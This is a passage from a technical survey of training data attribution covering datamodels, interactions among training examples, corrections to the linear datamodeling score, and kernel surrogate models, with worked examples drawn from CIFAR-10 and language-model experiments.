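Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, using a pool of 10,000 training photographs and random subsets of about 5,000. They used the margin as the output. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks with different seeds on every subset. Each of the 36,000 networks took about 30 seconds to train, for a total of roughly 300 GPU-hours. The networks classified about 71% of test photographs correctly.

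Almost half of the photographs had a normalised residual below 0.1. The fit was best for photographs where the networks were, on average, confidently right or wrong, and much worse for those near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. The estimates were somewhat noisy. When the researchers repeated the calculation with smaller values of ρ, the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals was about 0.8.

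A normalised residual below 0.1 is a weaker result than it seems, because the residual is divided by the average squared output, which includes the constant term. For the duplicates at α = 0.5, the constant contributes 0.5625 of the total of 0.75, and a surrogate gets that part right by predicting the average every time. The normalised residual is therefore 0.083, even though the linear datamodel explains only two-thirds of the variance between subsets.

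The normalised residual depends on the average output as well as on interactions, which could also explain some of the pattern near the decision boundary that Saunshi and colleagues left as an open question. If we add 2 to every output in the duplicates example, the normalised residual falls from 0.083 to 0.008. If we instead subtract 0.75, so that the average output is zero, it rises to 0.333. Neither change alters the effect of any removal. A photograph with an average margin near zero will therefore have a larger normalised residual than one with a large margin, even if their interactions are equally strong.

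Dividing the residual by 1 − h(0) instead would fix the problem, because 1 − h(0) contains only the variation between subsets. For the duplicates, this gives one-third regardless of the constant we add. We don't have this ratio for the 1,000 photographs, so the experiment shows that interactions are usually small compared with the average squared margin, but not that they are small compared with the effects of changing the data.

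### Why the weights depend on the sampling fraction

In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang derived a formula that relates a linear surrogate's weights to influence functions. They let each training example have a fractional weight and approximated f near the full training set, where every weight is 1. The slope of f as example i's weight changes is its influence function, Iᵢ. The curvature Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as example j's weight changes. If third-order effects are small and the number of subsets is large, then

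θᵢ ≈ Iᵢ − (1 − α) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ + ½(1 − 2α) Hᵢᵢ.

The surrogate's weight is the influence function plus a shift that depends on the sampling fraction. We can check this with the duplicates. The slope of z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ with respect to z₁ is 1 − z₂, which is 0 at the full set, so I₁ = 0. The curvature H₁₂ is −1 and H₁₁ is 0. The formula gives θ₁ = 0 + (1 − α) = 1 − α, which matches the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 found above and comes entirely from the shift. Adding up the influence functions would give 0 for the pair and miss the whole effect of removing both copies.

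The shift adds up curvature over all the training examples, so many weak interactions can change an example's weight as much as one strong one. If an example overlaps with 1,000 others, and each overlap has a curvature of −0.001, its weight at α = 0.5 is about 0.5 higher than its influence function.

When interactions are close to zero, the shift vanishes and the two methods agree. Zhang, Duan and Zhang found such a case in a small binary classification task. The true leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the linear surrogate's weights and 0.97 with the influence function estimates. The weights and the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with each other.

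The same researchers also found a case where a linear surrogate failed on random subsets. They trained a two-layer transformer to compute a quadratic formula in modular arithmetic. Under ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's parameters (a different quantity from H) kept rising during training. As it rose, the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the outputs of retrained models fell to 0.01. Two training methods that limit this curvature kept the correlation fairly steady. Whether effects add up can therefore depend on the training method as well as on which data the model learns from.

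Heidari and colleagues describe exactly how an example's weight in a linear datamodel depends on the sampling fraction α. For each example, they plot the average effect of adding it to the training set when every other example is present with probability t. The curve is a polynomial in t. Its height at t = α is the example's weight, and its height at t = 1 is the leave-one-out effect. For each duplicate, the curve is 1 − t, which falls from 1 when the other copy is always absent to 0 when it is always present.

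Adding up single effects over-counts duplicates when each copy's effect is measured with the other copy absent, and under-counts them when the other copy is present. If adding either copy or both changes the model's output by 1, the effects of adding each copy alone sum to 2. The two leave-one-out effects sum to 0, because removing one copy changes nothing while the other remains.

If f is additive, the curve is flat, so comparing weights fitted at several sampling fractions is a simple way to look for interactions. Ilyas and colleagues' public datamodels already cover four values of α for CIFAR-10. But the curve can also be flat when f is not additive, because opposite interactions can cancel. If example 1 helps only when example 2 is present, and does equal harm when example 3 is present, its average effect is zero at every t.

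### How removing a group magnifies small interactions

Saunshi and colleagues also derived the exact effect of removing a group R, averaged over random subsets:

α Σ θᵢ − Σ (−1)^|A| (α/(1 − α))^(|A|/2) c_A.

The first sum runs over the examples in R. It includes the factor α because a random subset contains each example only with probability α, and removing an absent example changes nothing. The second sum runs over every set A of two or more examples in R, where |A| is the number of examples in A and c_A is the coefficient of their interaction.

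For the duplicates at α = 0.9, the first part is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The interaction has a coefficient of −0.09, which the formula multiplies by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and this adds 0.81 to the effect. The total is 0.99, which is correct because 99% of random subsets contain at least one copy. The same coefficient adds only 0.09² = 0.0081 to the surrogate's average squared error. An interaction can therefore barely affect the held-out error and still make up most of the effect of a chosen removal. For an interaction among ten examples, the multiplier at α = 0.9 is 9⁵, or about 59,000.

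A good fit on random subsets does limit the error on a chosen group, but the limit soon becomes useless. Saunshi and colleagues showed that the interactions can contribute at most

(1 − α)^(−|R|/2) × √(squared error on random subsets).

For a group of 20 examples at α = 0.5, the first factor is 1,024. Even if the squared error is only 0.0001, the prediction for the group could be wrong by about 10, which is far more than most differences in margin.

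Saunshi and colleagues showed that such errors are possible in principle with an example in which a network classifies a target correctly only if its training set contains more than half of a particular group of related photographs. Feldman and Zhang's work on memorising rare cases suggests why a target might need several related examples. At α = 0.9, a random subset nearly always contains far more than half of the group, so adding or removing one photograph almost never changes the classification. Saunshi and colleagues argued that when α is above 0.5, the effect of removing a fixed share of the group exceeds the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. The exact weights for three group sizes at α = 0.9 show how quickly this factor grows.

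| Photographs in the group | Weight of each | Number removed | Predicted effect | True effect on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0015 | 6 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.0000064 | 11 | 0.00007 | 1 |
| 31 | 0.00000003 | 16 | 0.0000005 | 1 |

No practical number of training runs could distinguish the smaller weights from zero. Even a perfectly fitted linear surrogate would predict that removing the photographs has almost no effect.

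Nothing this extreme appeared in the CIFAR-10 removals, which the datamodels predicted well. Saunshi and colleagues noted that the effects there grew in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly. The predictions may have succeeded partly because Ilyas and colleagues ranked images by their datamodel weights, which passes over large redundant groups because each member has a small weight. But the predictions were also accurate when they removed the images most similar to the target, which should include near-duplicates. Strong thresholds are therefore probably uncommon among the photographs they tested.

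Additive predictions have been less accurate where researchers deliberately looked for interactions. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic steps. Two of the steps depended on removable training data, with three interchangeable groups of examples teaching each one. They fitted a linear surrogate, with a correction for subset size, to 1,024 random subsets. On new random subsets, its squared error was about two-thirds of the variance. When they removed all three groups that taught one step, its typical error in the log-probability of the correct answer was 2.7, or a factor of about 15 in the probability itself.

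*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested sums of influence functions on groups built from similar examples, using six combinations of datasets and models. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the true change in test loss after retraining without each group was strong for handwritten digits but close to zero for the harder combinations. Adding a term for each pair of examples raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

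The pairwise terms also indicate which examples interact. For a simple two-class classifier, Heo and colleagues proved that similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels help more together than the sum of their separate effects. The second kind of pair helps locate the boundary between the classes. A deletion request for many similar pictures of one subject would mostly involve redundant examples.

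Additivity causes a related problem when people choose data to add. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. Accounting for interactions between examples raised the average to 66.9. In smaller tests with images, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, so the selected set left out much of what the model needed to learn.

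### Measuring the margin instead of the probability

In the threshold example, the output is whether the network is right, or how likely it is to give the right label. Such an output saturates, because once the probability is close to 1, further helpful examples can hardly raise it. The margin has no upper limit, and Saunshi and colleagues suggested this might be why group effects on CIFAR-10 looked so close to additive.

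Suppose the threshold is softer, and each of ten related photographs raises the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2, from −10 with none to 10 with all ten. Removing one photograph from the full set lowers the probability by only 0.0003, from 0.99995 to 0.99966. Adding up ten such effects predicts a drop of 0.003, but removing all ten lowers the probability by almost 1. Removing one photograph lowers the log-odds by 2 and removing all ten lowers them by 20, so the effects add up exactly in log-odds. Saunshi and colleagues proved that this holds for any threshold of this smooth kind, whatever group we remove.

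Ilyas and colleagues' margin compares the correct label with only the most likely wrong label, while the log-odds compare it with all the wrong labels together. The two are equal when there are only two classes, and close when one wrong label is much more likely than the others. Switching from right-or-wrong answers to margins greatly improved the CIFAR-10 datamodels, as this account predicts. But the margin also carries more information and has better-behaved noise, so the improvement doesn't establish that saturation was the cause.

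Heo and colleagues' results may also depend on their choice of output, which was the loss. A classifier's loss levels off near zero as its margin grows, so some of the interactions they found could come from this leveling off and might be weaker if measured on the margin.

Changing the output removes only the interactions caused by saturation. If the network learns nothing new from the second copy of a photograph, that copy adds nothing to the margin. The margin then behaves like the function f in the duplicate example, so a linear surrogate fitted at α = 0.9 still predicts only a fifth of the true effect of removing both copies.

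## Checking a surrogate against real retraining

A surrogate can fit random subsets closely and still misjudge the removal someone cares about, so its users need to compare its predictions with the outputs of retrained models. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK* as a common test for all methods that give each training example a score. These scores can come from regression on many retrained models or from the gradients of one model. Park and colleagues also considered simpler tests, but looking at the top-ranked examples is subjective, measuring every leave-one-out effect takes too much computation, and results on side tasks such as finding mislabelled examples may depend too much on the task.

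### The linear datamodeling score

The score for a set of predictions takes five steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each with the same sampling fraction α, usually one half.
2. Train models on each subset, usually with several seeds, and average their outputs on the target.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks.
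5. Repeat this for many targets and average the correlations.

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means they do no better than chance.

We can compute a small one for the earlier example of four photographs, where photographs 2 and 3 are copies of each other. The fitted weights were 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. Suppose we draw four of the six possible halves.

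| Photographs in the subset | Sum of weights | Predicted rank | True margin | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 2.55 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.45 | 3 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here the squared differences sum to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The surrogate puts the last two subsets in the wrong order because it gives photograph 3 only half of its true value when the other copy is missing. The surrogate's baseline would add the same amount to every prediction, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranks.

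Testing a surrogate takes far fewer training runs than fitting one, because the test estimates an average correlation instead of tens of thousands of weights. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models were enough. They also noted that a datamodel is close to the best possible method by this measure, since its regression directly fits the outputs of models trained on random subsets. A datamodel's high LDS is therefore evidence that the regression worked, but weaker evidence that the datamodel can predict the effects of removals unlike those in its fitting data.

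### Training noise makes good predictions look worse

Vary and colleagues examined why a measured LDS differs from the score that unlimited retraining would give. The error comes from training noise in the retrained outputs, randomness in the attribution method's scores, and too few subsets. To study these sources, they trained 12,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and 8,000 language models on each of QNLI and WikiText-2 (400 subsets with 20 seeds each).

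Training noise has a simple effect. It is zero on average and unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But it makes the outputs more spread out, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. If λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and we average R seeds per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

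Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the expected score of a perfect predictor, which is the highest possible expected score. The table shows this score for the median ratios given earlier.

| Dataset | Median λ | Perfect predictor, one seed | Perfect predictor, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Even with twenty seeds, a perfect predictor would reach only 0.92 on CIFAR-10. These figures are for ordinary correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution, which lowers the CIFAR-10 figures slightly, to 0.46 and 0.75. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average in the 220 settings they tested, although the WikiText-2 outputs departed from a normal distribution.

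Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. A five-seed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.41 on QNLI. Comparing methods on the same dataset is safer, because for any one target the noise shrinks every method's score by the same factor.

The correction needs at least two seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues compute the variance in outputs between seeds on each subset and average it over all subsets. They divide this average by R, the number of seeds per subset, to get the noise variance left in the averaged outputs. They then subtract this from the variance between subsets and recompute the correlation. For example, with λ = 3.43 and two seeds, the observed variance is 2.7 times the variance due to the data, so a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × √2.7, or about 0.49.

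Averaging more seeds also reduces the noise, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues proved that, without the correction, the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of training runs under the best balance of seeds and subsets, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

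Researchers may still want a five-seed score to compare with earlier results. Vary and colleagues reproduced five-seed scores by estimating λ from two seeds and adding back the expected noise, which took two to five times fewer training runs for the same accuracy. The correction is less reliable for very noisy targets. To avoid dividing by a variance close to zero, they keep the corrected variance to at least a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this limit can leave some of the shrinkage in place when λ is above 6.

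### Random scores and too few subsets

The predictions can be noisy too. A gradient-based score depends on which trained model supplied the gradients, and a datamodel's weights depend on which random subsets went into the regression. Averaging the scores from E independent models reduces this noise by the same rule, with E in place of R. This improves the predictor, whereas averaging the retrained outputs only makes the test more accurate. Vary and colleagues used two models, or five for the noisiest method, to forecast how much a larger group would help, and their forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured scores.

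A published LDS therefore depends on both the method and the amount of averaging. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.257 for EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, on a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on WikiText. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 for the same method on a similar task, averaging scores over ten models and outputs over five seeds. Other settings also differed, including the batch size, so we cannot tell how much of the gap came from averaging.

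Tuning also affects the score. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.11 for its method on a small language model, the best result from a wide search over settings. Someone without retrained models to tune against might not find those settings.

The third source of error is a bias that makes scores based on few subsets too low. Let ρ be the true rank correlation. Let τ be the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions and outputs put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With m subsets, the average measured score is

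ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(m + 1).

For weak and moderate correlations in normally distributed data, τ is about two-thirds of ρ, so the measured score is too low by a fraction of roughly 1/(m + 1), which is 20% with four subsets, 3% with 32 and 1% with 96. Averaging over thousands of targets doesn't remove this error, because it is in the same direction for most of them.

Vary and colleagues remove the bias with a formula from 1948:

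corrected score = ((m + 1) × measured score − 3τ) / (m − 2).

In the example with four photographs, five of the six pairs of subsets are in the right order, so τ is 0.67. The corrected score is (5 × 0.8 − 2)/2 = 1.0, which is too high, since the correlation over all six halves is 0.82. The correction removes a systematic error, but a score from four subsets and one target is still very noisy.

Most of that noise averaged out across 2,000 CIFAR-10 targets. Measured against the score from all 300 subsets, corrected scores from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2%, and corrected scores from 32 were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96. In tests with 100 subsets and five seeds, however, training noise lowers the CIFAR-10 score by about 23%, compared with 1% for this bias.

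### What a corrected score leaves out

Even a perfectly measured LDS describes only random subsets, so it can miss the interactions that matter most when someone removes a chosen group.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *LoRIF*, using two gradient-based methods, LoRIF and the older LoGRA. On GPT-2 models trained on encyclopedia text, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.34 and LoGRA 0.31. For each of ten targets, they then removed the training passages that each method ranked highest and retrained with three seeds. Removing a quarter of the 232,585 passages raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13.1 for LoRIF's choices and 12.7 for LoGRA's, the same order as the LDS. When they removed only 128 passages, the increases were 0.87 and 0.90, too close to separate with ten targets. A small advantage in LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method is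 better at finding a small set of important examples.

The LDS also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If we multiply all four photograph weights by ten, the ranks and the score of 0.8 stay the same, but the surrogate predicts that removing photograph 1 will lower the margin by 8 instead of 0.8. Someone deciding whether a removal matters needs to know the size of the effect, so the test should also include an error in the units of the output. Heidari and colleagues report this error for both random subsets and removals.

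The LDS tests sums of scores, which puts surrogates that represent interactions at a disadvantage. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. All four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair division of credit gives each a score of 1/4. Adding the scores then predicts 1/2 for every subset of two groups, but the output is 1 for four of these six subsets and 0 for the other two. Because the predictions are all equal, their correlation with the outputs is undefined. A surrogate that predicted the output for each subset directly could get all six right.

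In a test with eight groups, Heidari and colleagues fitted a surrogate that could represent interactions and compared its predictions with the outputs of retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.74 when they used the surrogate's predictions directly, but 0.39 when they reduced the surrogate to one score per group and added up the scores. For a linear surrogate, it was 0.34 either way. A fair comparison between linear and nonlinear surrogates should therefore use direct predictions.

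### Measuring the effect of a single example

Removing one example at a time would avoid the question of additivity, but the effects are often too small to measure. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RL-IF*, which studies reinforcement learning, where a model learns from records of its own actions. Removing one record changed the model's final behaviour far less than chance events during training did. For their LDS tests on two simulated robots, they removed 4,096 records at a time and retrained 32 times for each removal.

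Two versions of their estimator had almost identical scores in these tests, 0.191 and 0.192 on one robot. In a much simpler game, where they could measure single removals, the two versions' correlations with the true effects were 0.46 and 0.69. This is a reason to measure single removals where possible, but it doesn't show that the LDS missed a real difference, because the uncertainty was large and the tasks were different.

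Li and colleagues made single removals feasible for a language model by using a small training set. They picked 50 of 1,024 text passages at random and trained GPT-2 without each one, using 50 seeds per passage. Including 50 models trained on all the passages, this took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects, averaged over 487 targets, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. LoRIF also had the higher LDS in this case.

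*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, August 2026) measured the effects of single examples in full pre-training, in which a language model learns from scratch on a large body of text. Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of eight seeds, they trained one model on the normal data and three others with one of the 256 rows of text replaced in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. This gave 24 pairs of changed and unchanged runs, with the models in each pair identical up to the replacement and trained on the same data afterwards.

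Each changed run replaced a row rather than just deleting it, so it also lacked the original row. To isolate the effect of a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the two runs that had received passages about people, because their replacement rows were otherwise the same. Fifty steps later, each passage's loss was lower in the model that had trained on it than in the other, by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds and corresponds to giving each token a probability about 4% higher on average.

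By the end of training, neither effect was still detectable. For the invented person, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.025 or more, so the original effect of 0.039 had very likely shrunk. For the real person, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 or more. The original effect was smaller than that, so this passage provides little evidence that the effect faded.

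The replacement still had a lasting effect on the parameters. At the end of training, the distance between a changed model's parameters and its twin's was 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. This distance was almost the same for random characters as for ordinary prose, so it didn't reflect the content of the text.

Speck and Shepard also mixed the parameters of two models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two original losses. This rise was only 3% as large for a changed model and its twin as for models with different seeds. Parameter distance is therefore a poor way to measure how much an example changed a model's behaviour, or to check whether a developer has removed the example's influence.

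The results also show why one retraining isn't enough to measure a small effect, even with a fixed seed. A tiny change to the data alters the rest of training, and some of the resulting differences have nothing to do with the content of the change. At the final step, the largest difference Speck and Shepard found between changed models and their twins was on a passage the changed models had never been trained on.

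The experiment covers one model size and one point early in training. A passage that appears near the end of training, or many times, could have a lasting effect. But the true leave-one-out effect of an ordinary passage that appears once may be so small that researchers could not distinguish a good prediction from a prediction of zero with any practical number of runs.

### Tests for models too large to retrain

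When even a second training run is too expensive, researchers use tests that don't require one. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, the tail-patch score, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for a model with 8 billion parameters. They take the ten examples that the attribution method ranks highest for a target text. For each example, they train the finished model for one more step on that example alone and measure how much the probability of the target text rises. They start from the finished model each time and average the increases over examples and targets.

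Later versions need less compute. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the 128 highest-ranked examples together in one step and measures the change in log-probability. Li and colleagues used 8 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters and 48 for one with 70 billion. They also adjusted the learning rate by hand, so scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

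Li and colleagues computed the tail-patch score and the LDS on GPT-2 for several methods and settings to see how well the first tracks the second. The relationship was nearly linear, with one clear exception, a method that ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues suspect that this method does badly because it doesn't look for examples that produce large parameter updates. The agreement is useful for choosing between gradient-based methods, but it comes from one small model and is weaker evidence for other kinds of methods.

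The tail-patch score may also differ from the effect of removal because it measures the effect of adding an example, which can be large even when removing the example would do nothing. If a training set contains ten copies of a text, the model may lose nothing when one copy is missing, but another step on that text can still make similar text more probable. The extra step also comes at the end of training, so its effect has no time to fade, unlike the effect of the invented person's passage. The test uses only the highest-ranked examples, so it doesn't check the scores of the rest, and it doesn't predict how large the effect of any removal would be.

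Retrieval tests are a more distant substitute for retraining. Chang and colleagues also checked whether the highest-ranked texts stated the fact that the model was completing. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, was better at finding such texts than their gradient-based method, but the texts it found raised the probability of the answer less. Some of the texts found by the gradient-based method didn't state the fact and only made the answer more likely in general, for example by mentioning a common name. A method can therefore do well on retrieval without identifying the data that affected the model. *Bergson* includes a similar retrieval test with artificial facts.

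*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) instead mislabels 10% of the training examples and tests whether a method ranks them above the correctly labelled ones. The test uses each example's score for its effect on itself, so it can show whether a method finds bad data, but not whether the method can predict how a model trained without that data would behave on another target.

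## Surrogates that represent interactions between parts of the training data

A linear datamodel has no terms for interactions between training examples, so it can't predict them no matter how many retrained models it is fitted to. One remedy is to add a weight for each pair of training examples that counts only when both are in the subset, and then weights for larger groups. But the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion triples, and Ilyas and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of networks to estimate just the 50,000 weights for individual images.

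Researchers therefore usually fit interactions between groups of examples. They divide the training data into at most a few dozen groups, for example by task or by source, and include or leave out each group as a whole. The inclusion vector z then has one entry per group. With 24 groups, there are only 276 pairs and 2,024 triples.

Grouping also makes random subsets more useful for predicting the effects of deliberate removals. If three groups teach the same fact, one in eight random subsets containing half the groups will omit all three, so about 125 of 1,000 subsets will lack that fact. If many related examples were sampled individually, a subset would almost never omit them all. However, someone must choose the groups before training starts, and the surrogate cannot predict the effect of removing half a group.

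Some interactions between single training examples are strong enough to find, and finding a few of them is much easier than estimating every interaction. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a search for a small number of important interactions and applies it to CIFAR-10 training images. For randomly selected test images, the search found very similar training images that were redundant, and images from different classes that helped in combination.

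### Predicting from similar subsets

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, published by Zhang, Duan and Zhang in February 2026, proposes predicting a subset's outcome from the outcomes of similar subsets. The similarity of two subsets depends on D, the number of groups that are in one but not the other:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γD).

Identical subsets have a similarity of 1, and γ sets how quickly the similarity falls as they diverge. This formula is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. If the outcomes of m subsets are known, the surrogate is a weighted sum of the new subset's similarities to them:

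g(z) = θ₁k(z₁, z) + θ₂k(z₂, z) + … + θₘk(zₘ, z).

Here zᵢ is the inclusion vector of the i-th observed subset, and yᵢ is its outcome. Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖² is larger for functions that vary more sharply between similar subsets, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Let K be the m-by-m matrix of similarities between the observed subsets, and I the identity matrix. The solution is then

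θ = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

The surrogate has one weight for each observed subset instead of one for each possible interaction, so a few dozen outcomes are enough to fit it.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang prove that an RBF surrogate can match any function exactly if it has the outcomes of all subsets, so the kernel doesn't rule out any interaction. With few outcomes, however, the penalty determines which interactions the surrogate can learn. If we rewrite the kernel using the uncorrelated terms from Saunshi and colleagues' analysis, at α = 0.5, each additional group in an interaction multiplies the penalty on its squared coefficient by 1/tanh(γ/2). With the default setting of γ = 1/d for d groups, this factor is about 100 when there are 50 groups. The penalty on an interaction among four groups is then about a million times the penalty on a single effect of the same size, so the surrogate strongly favours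 single effects and interactions among very few groups.

### Simulating removals without retraining

Even 50 training runs can be too many for a large model. Zhang, Duan and Zhang avoid them by approximating what training on each subset would do. They start with a model whose parameters are W₀, such as a language model that a developer is about to fine-tune. Let h(x; W) be the model's output on input x with parameters W. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, then

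h(x; W) ≈ h(x; W₀) + ∇h(x; W₀) · (W − W₀),

where ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. This is a first-order expansion, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the parameters. The simulation takes four steps:

1. Compute the output and gradient for every training and test example once, at W₀.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it greatly while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.
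3. For each subset, find the parameter change that minimises the loss on its examples, using the expansion in place of the network. For a classifier, this is a logistic regression with the shortened gradients as inputs, and it takes a few seconds.
4. Use that parameter change to approximate the outputs on the test examples, and record the resulting loss as the subset's outcome.

Two papers from September 2024 had tested the same expansion. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* reports an error within 3.5% for fine-tuned models whose parameters had moved by up to 10%. In two of its test settings, 94% of the models fine-tuned on random sets of tasks stayed within that distance. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, so the models' parameters moved by only 0.05% to 0.25%. The relative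 error was between about 0.001% and 0.1%.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang measured the error of the expansion in four settings, and how far the predictions of linear and RBF surrogates were from the subset outcomes. These residuals are on different scales in different settings, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | Parts included or left out | Error of the expansion | Residual, linear | Residual, RBF |
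|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 50 random sets of 1,000 images | 1.02% | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 25 blocks of equations | 2.40% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Prompts for a language model | 50 worked examples | 0.51% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Simulated robot control | 10 tasks | 0.43% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the error on two prompting tasks was between 0.07% and 1.8%.

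These errors are fractions of the whole output, so they look smaller than they would as fractions of the change a removal causes. If removing a group changes the output by 2%, an error of 1% could be half the effect. Zhang, Duan and Zhang also prove that when the expansion is accurate, the simulated parameters fit each training subset almost as well as the best parameters nearby. But parameters that fit the training data equally well can still give different outputs on the target.

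The simulation removes data only from training after W₀. If the starting model has already learned from a group, its outputs and gradients still reflect that group even when the simulation leaves it out. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of retraining only the last layer failed for a similar reason. The method therefore works much better for questions about fine-tuning data than for questions about the data used to train the starting model.

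### What the kernel surrogate improved

Part of the drop in the residuals does not come from modelling interactions. Zhang, Duan and Zhang also tried a degree-1 polynomial kernel, which gives each group one fixed weight, just as a linear surrogate does. On modular arithmetic, its residual was 2.2, compared with 4.6 for the linear surrogate and 1.5 for the RBF kernel. More than three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without any interactions, probably because kernel ridge regression penalises large weights, which helps when estimating 25 weights from only 40 subsets. On CIFAR-10, the degree-1 residual was 3.8, so most of the improvement there required a nonlinear surrogate.

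The paper's abstract reports a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but the experiments measure the rank correlation between predictions and the actual outcomes of training on random subsets, as in the LDS.

| Setting | Influence functions | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic formula | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
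| Prompts, film-review sentiment | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Prompts, coin flips | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Simulated robot control | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The relative gains over the linear surrogate average about 25%, but range from 5% for robot control to 67% for modular addition. The modular addition result is also the least certain, because its standard deviation over five runs was 0.12, as large as the absolute gain. In the arithmetic and robot settings, the surrogate was fitted to 40 of the 50 subsets. If the other ten formed the test set, each correlation would be very noisy.

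The kernel surrogate did have a clear advantage in one difficult case. It still fit the outcomes for the quadratic formula under ordinary gradient descent, where the linear surrogate had failed.

In the prompting experiments, Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, received four worked examples before each question, and its parameters stayed fixed. Each subset was four examples chosen from 50, and the outcome was the model's loss on the questions. Zhang, Duan and Zhang fitted the surrogate to 80 of 200 subsets. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The other was to read whether each of several people flipped a coin and decide whether the coin was still heads up. With 500 candidate examples instead of 50, the correlations were 0.31 for film reviews and 0.53 for coin flips, close to the results in the table.

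They then used the surrogate to choose examples for the prompt, scoring each one by the average predicted outcome of random subsets that included it and keeping the best four. The loss was 0.16 on film reviews and 0.02 on coin flips, compared with 0.20 and 0.05 for examples chosen by the linear surrogate, but these differences are no larger than the standard deviations. The choices still made sense, because the most helpful coin-flip examples had the same pattern of flips as the question, while the most harmful ones had a different pattern and the opposite answer.

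### Interaction degree and tensor rank

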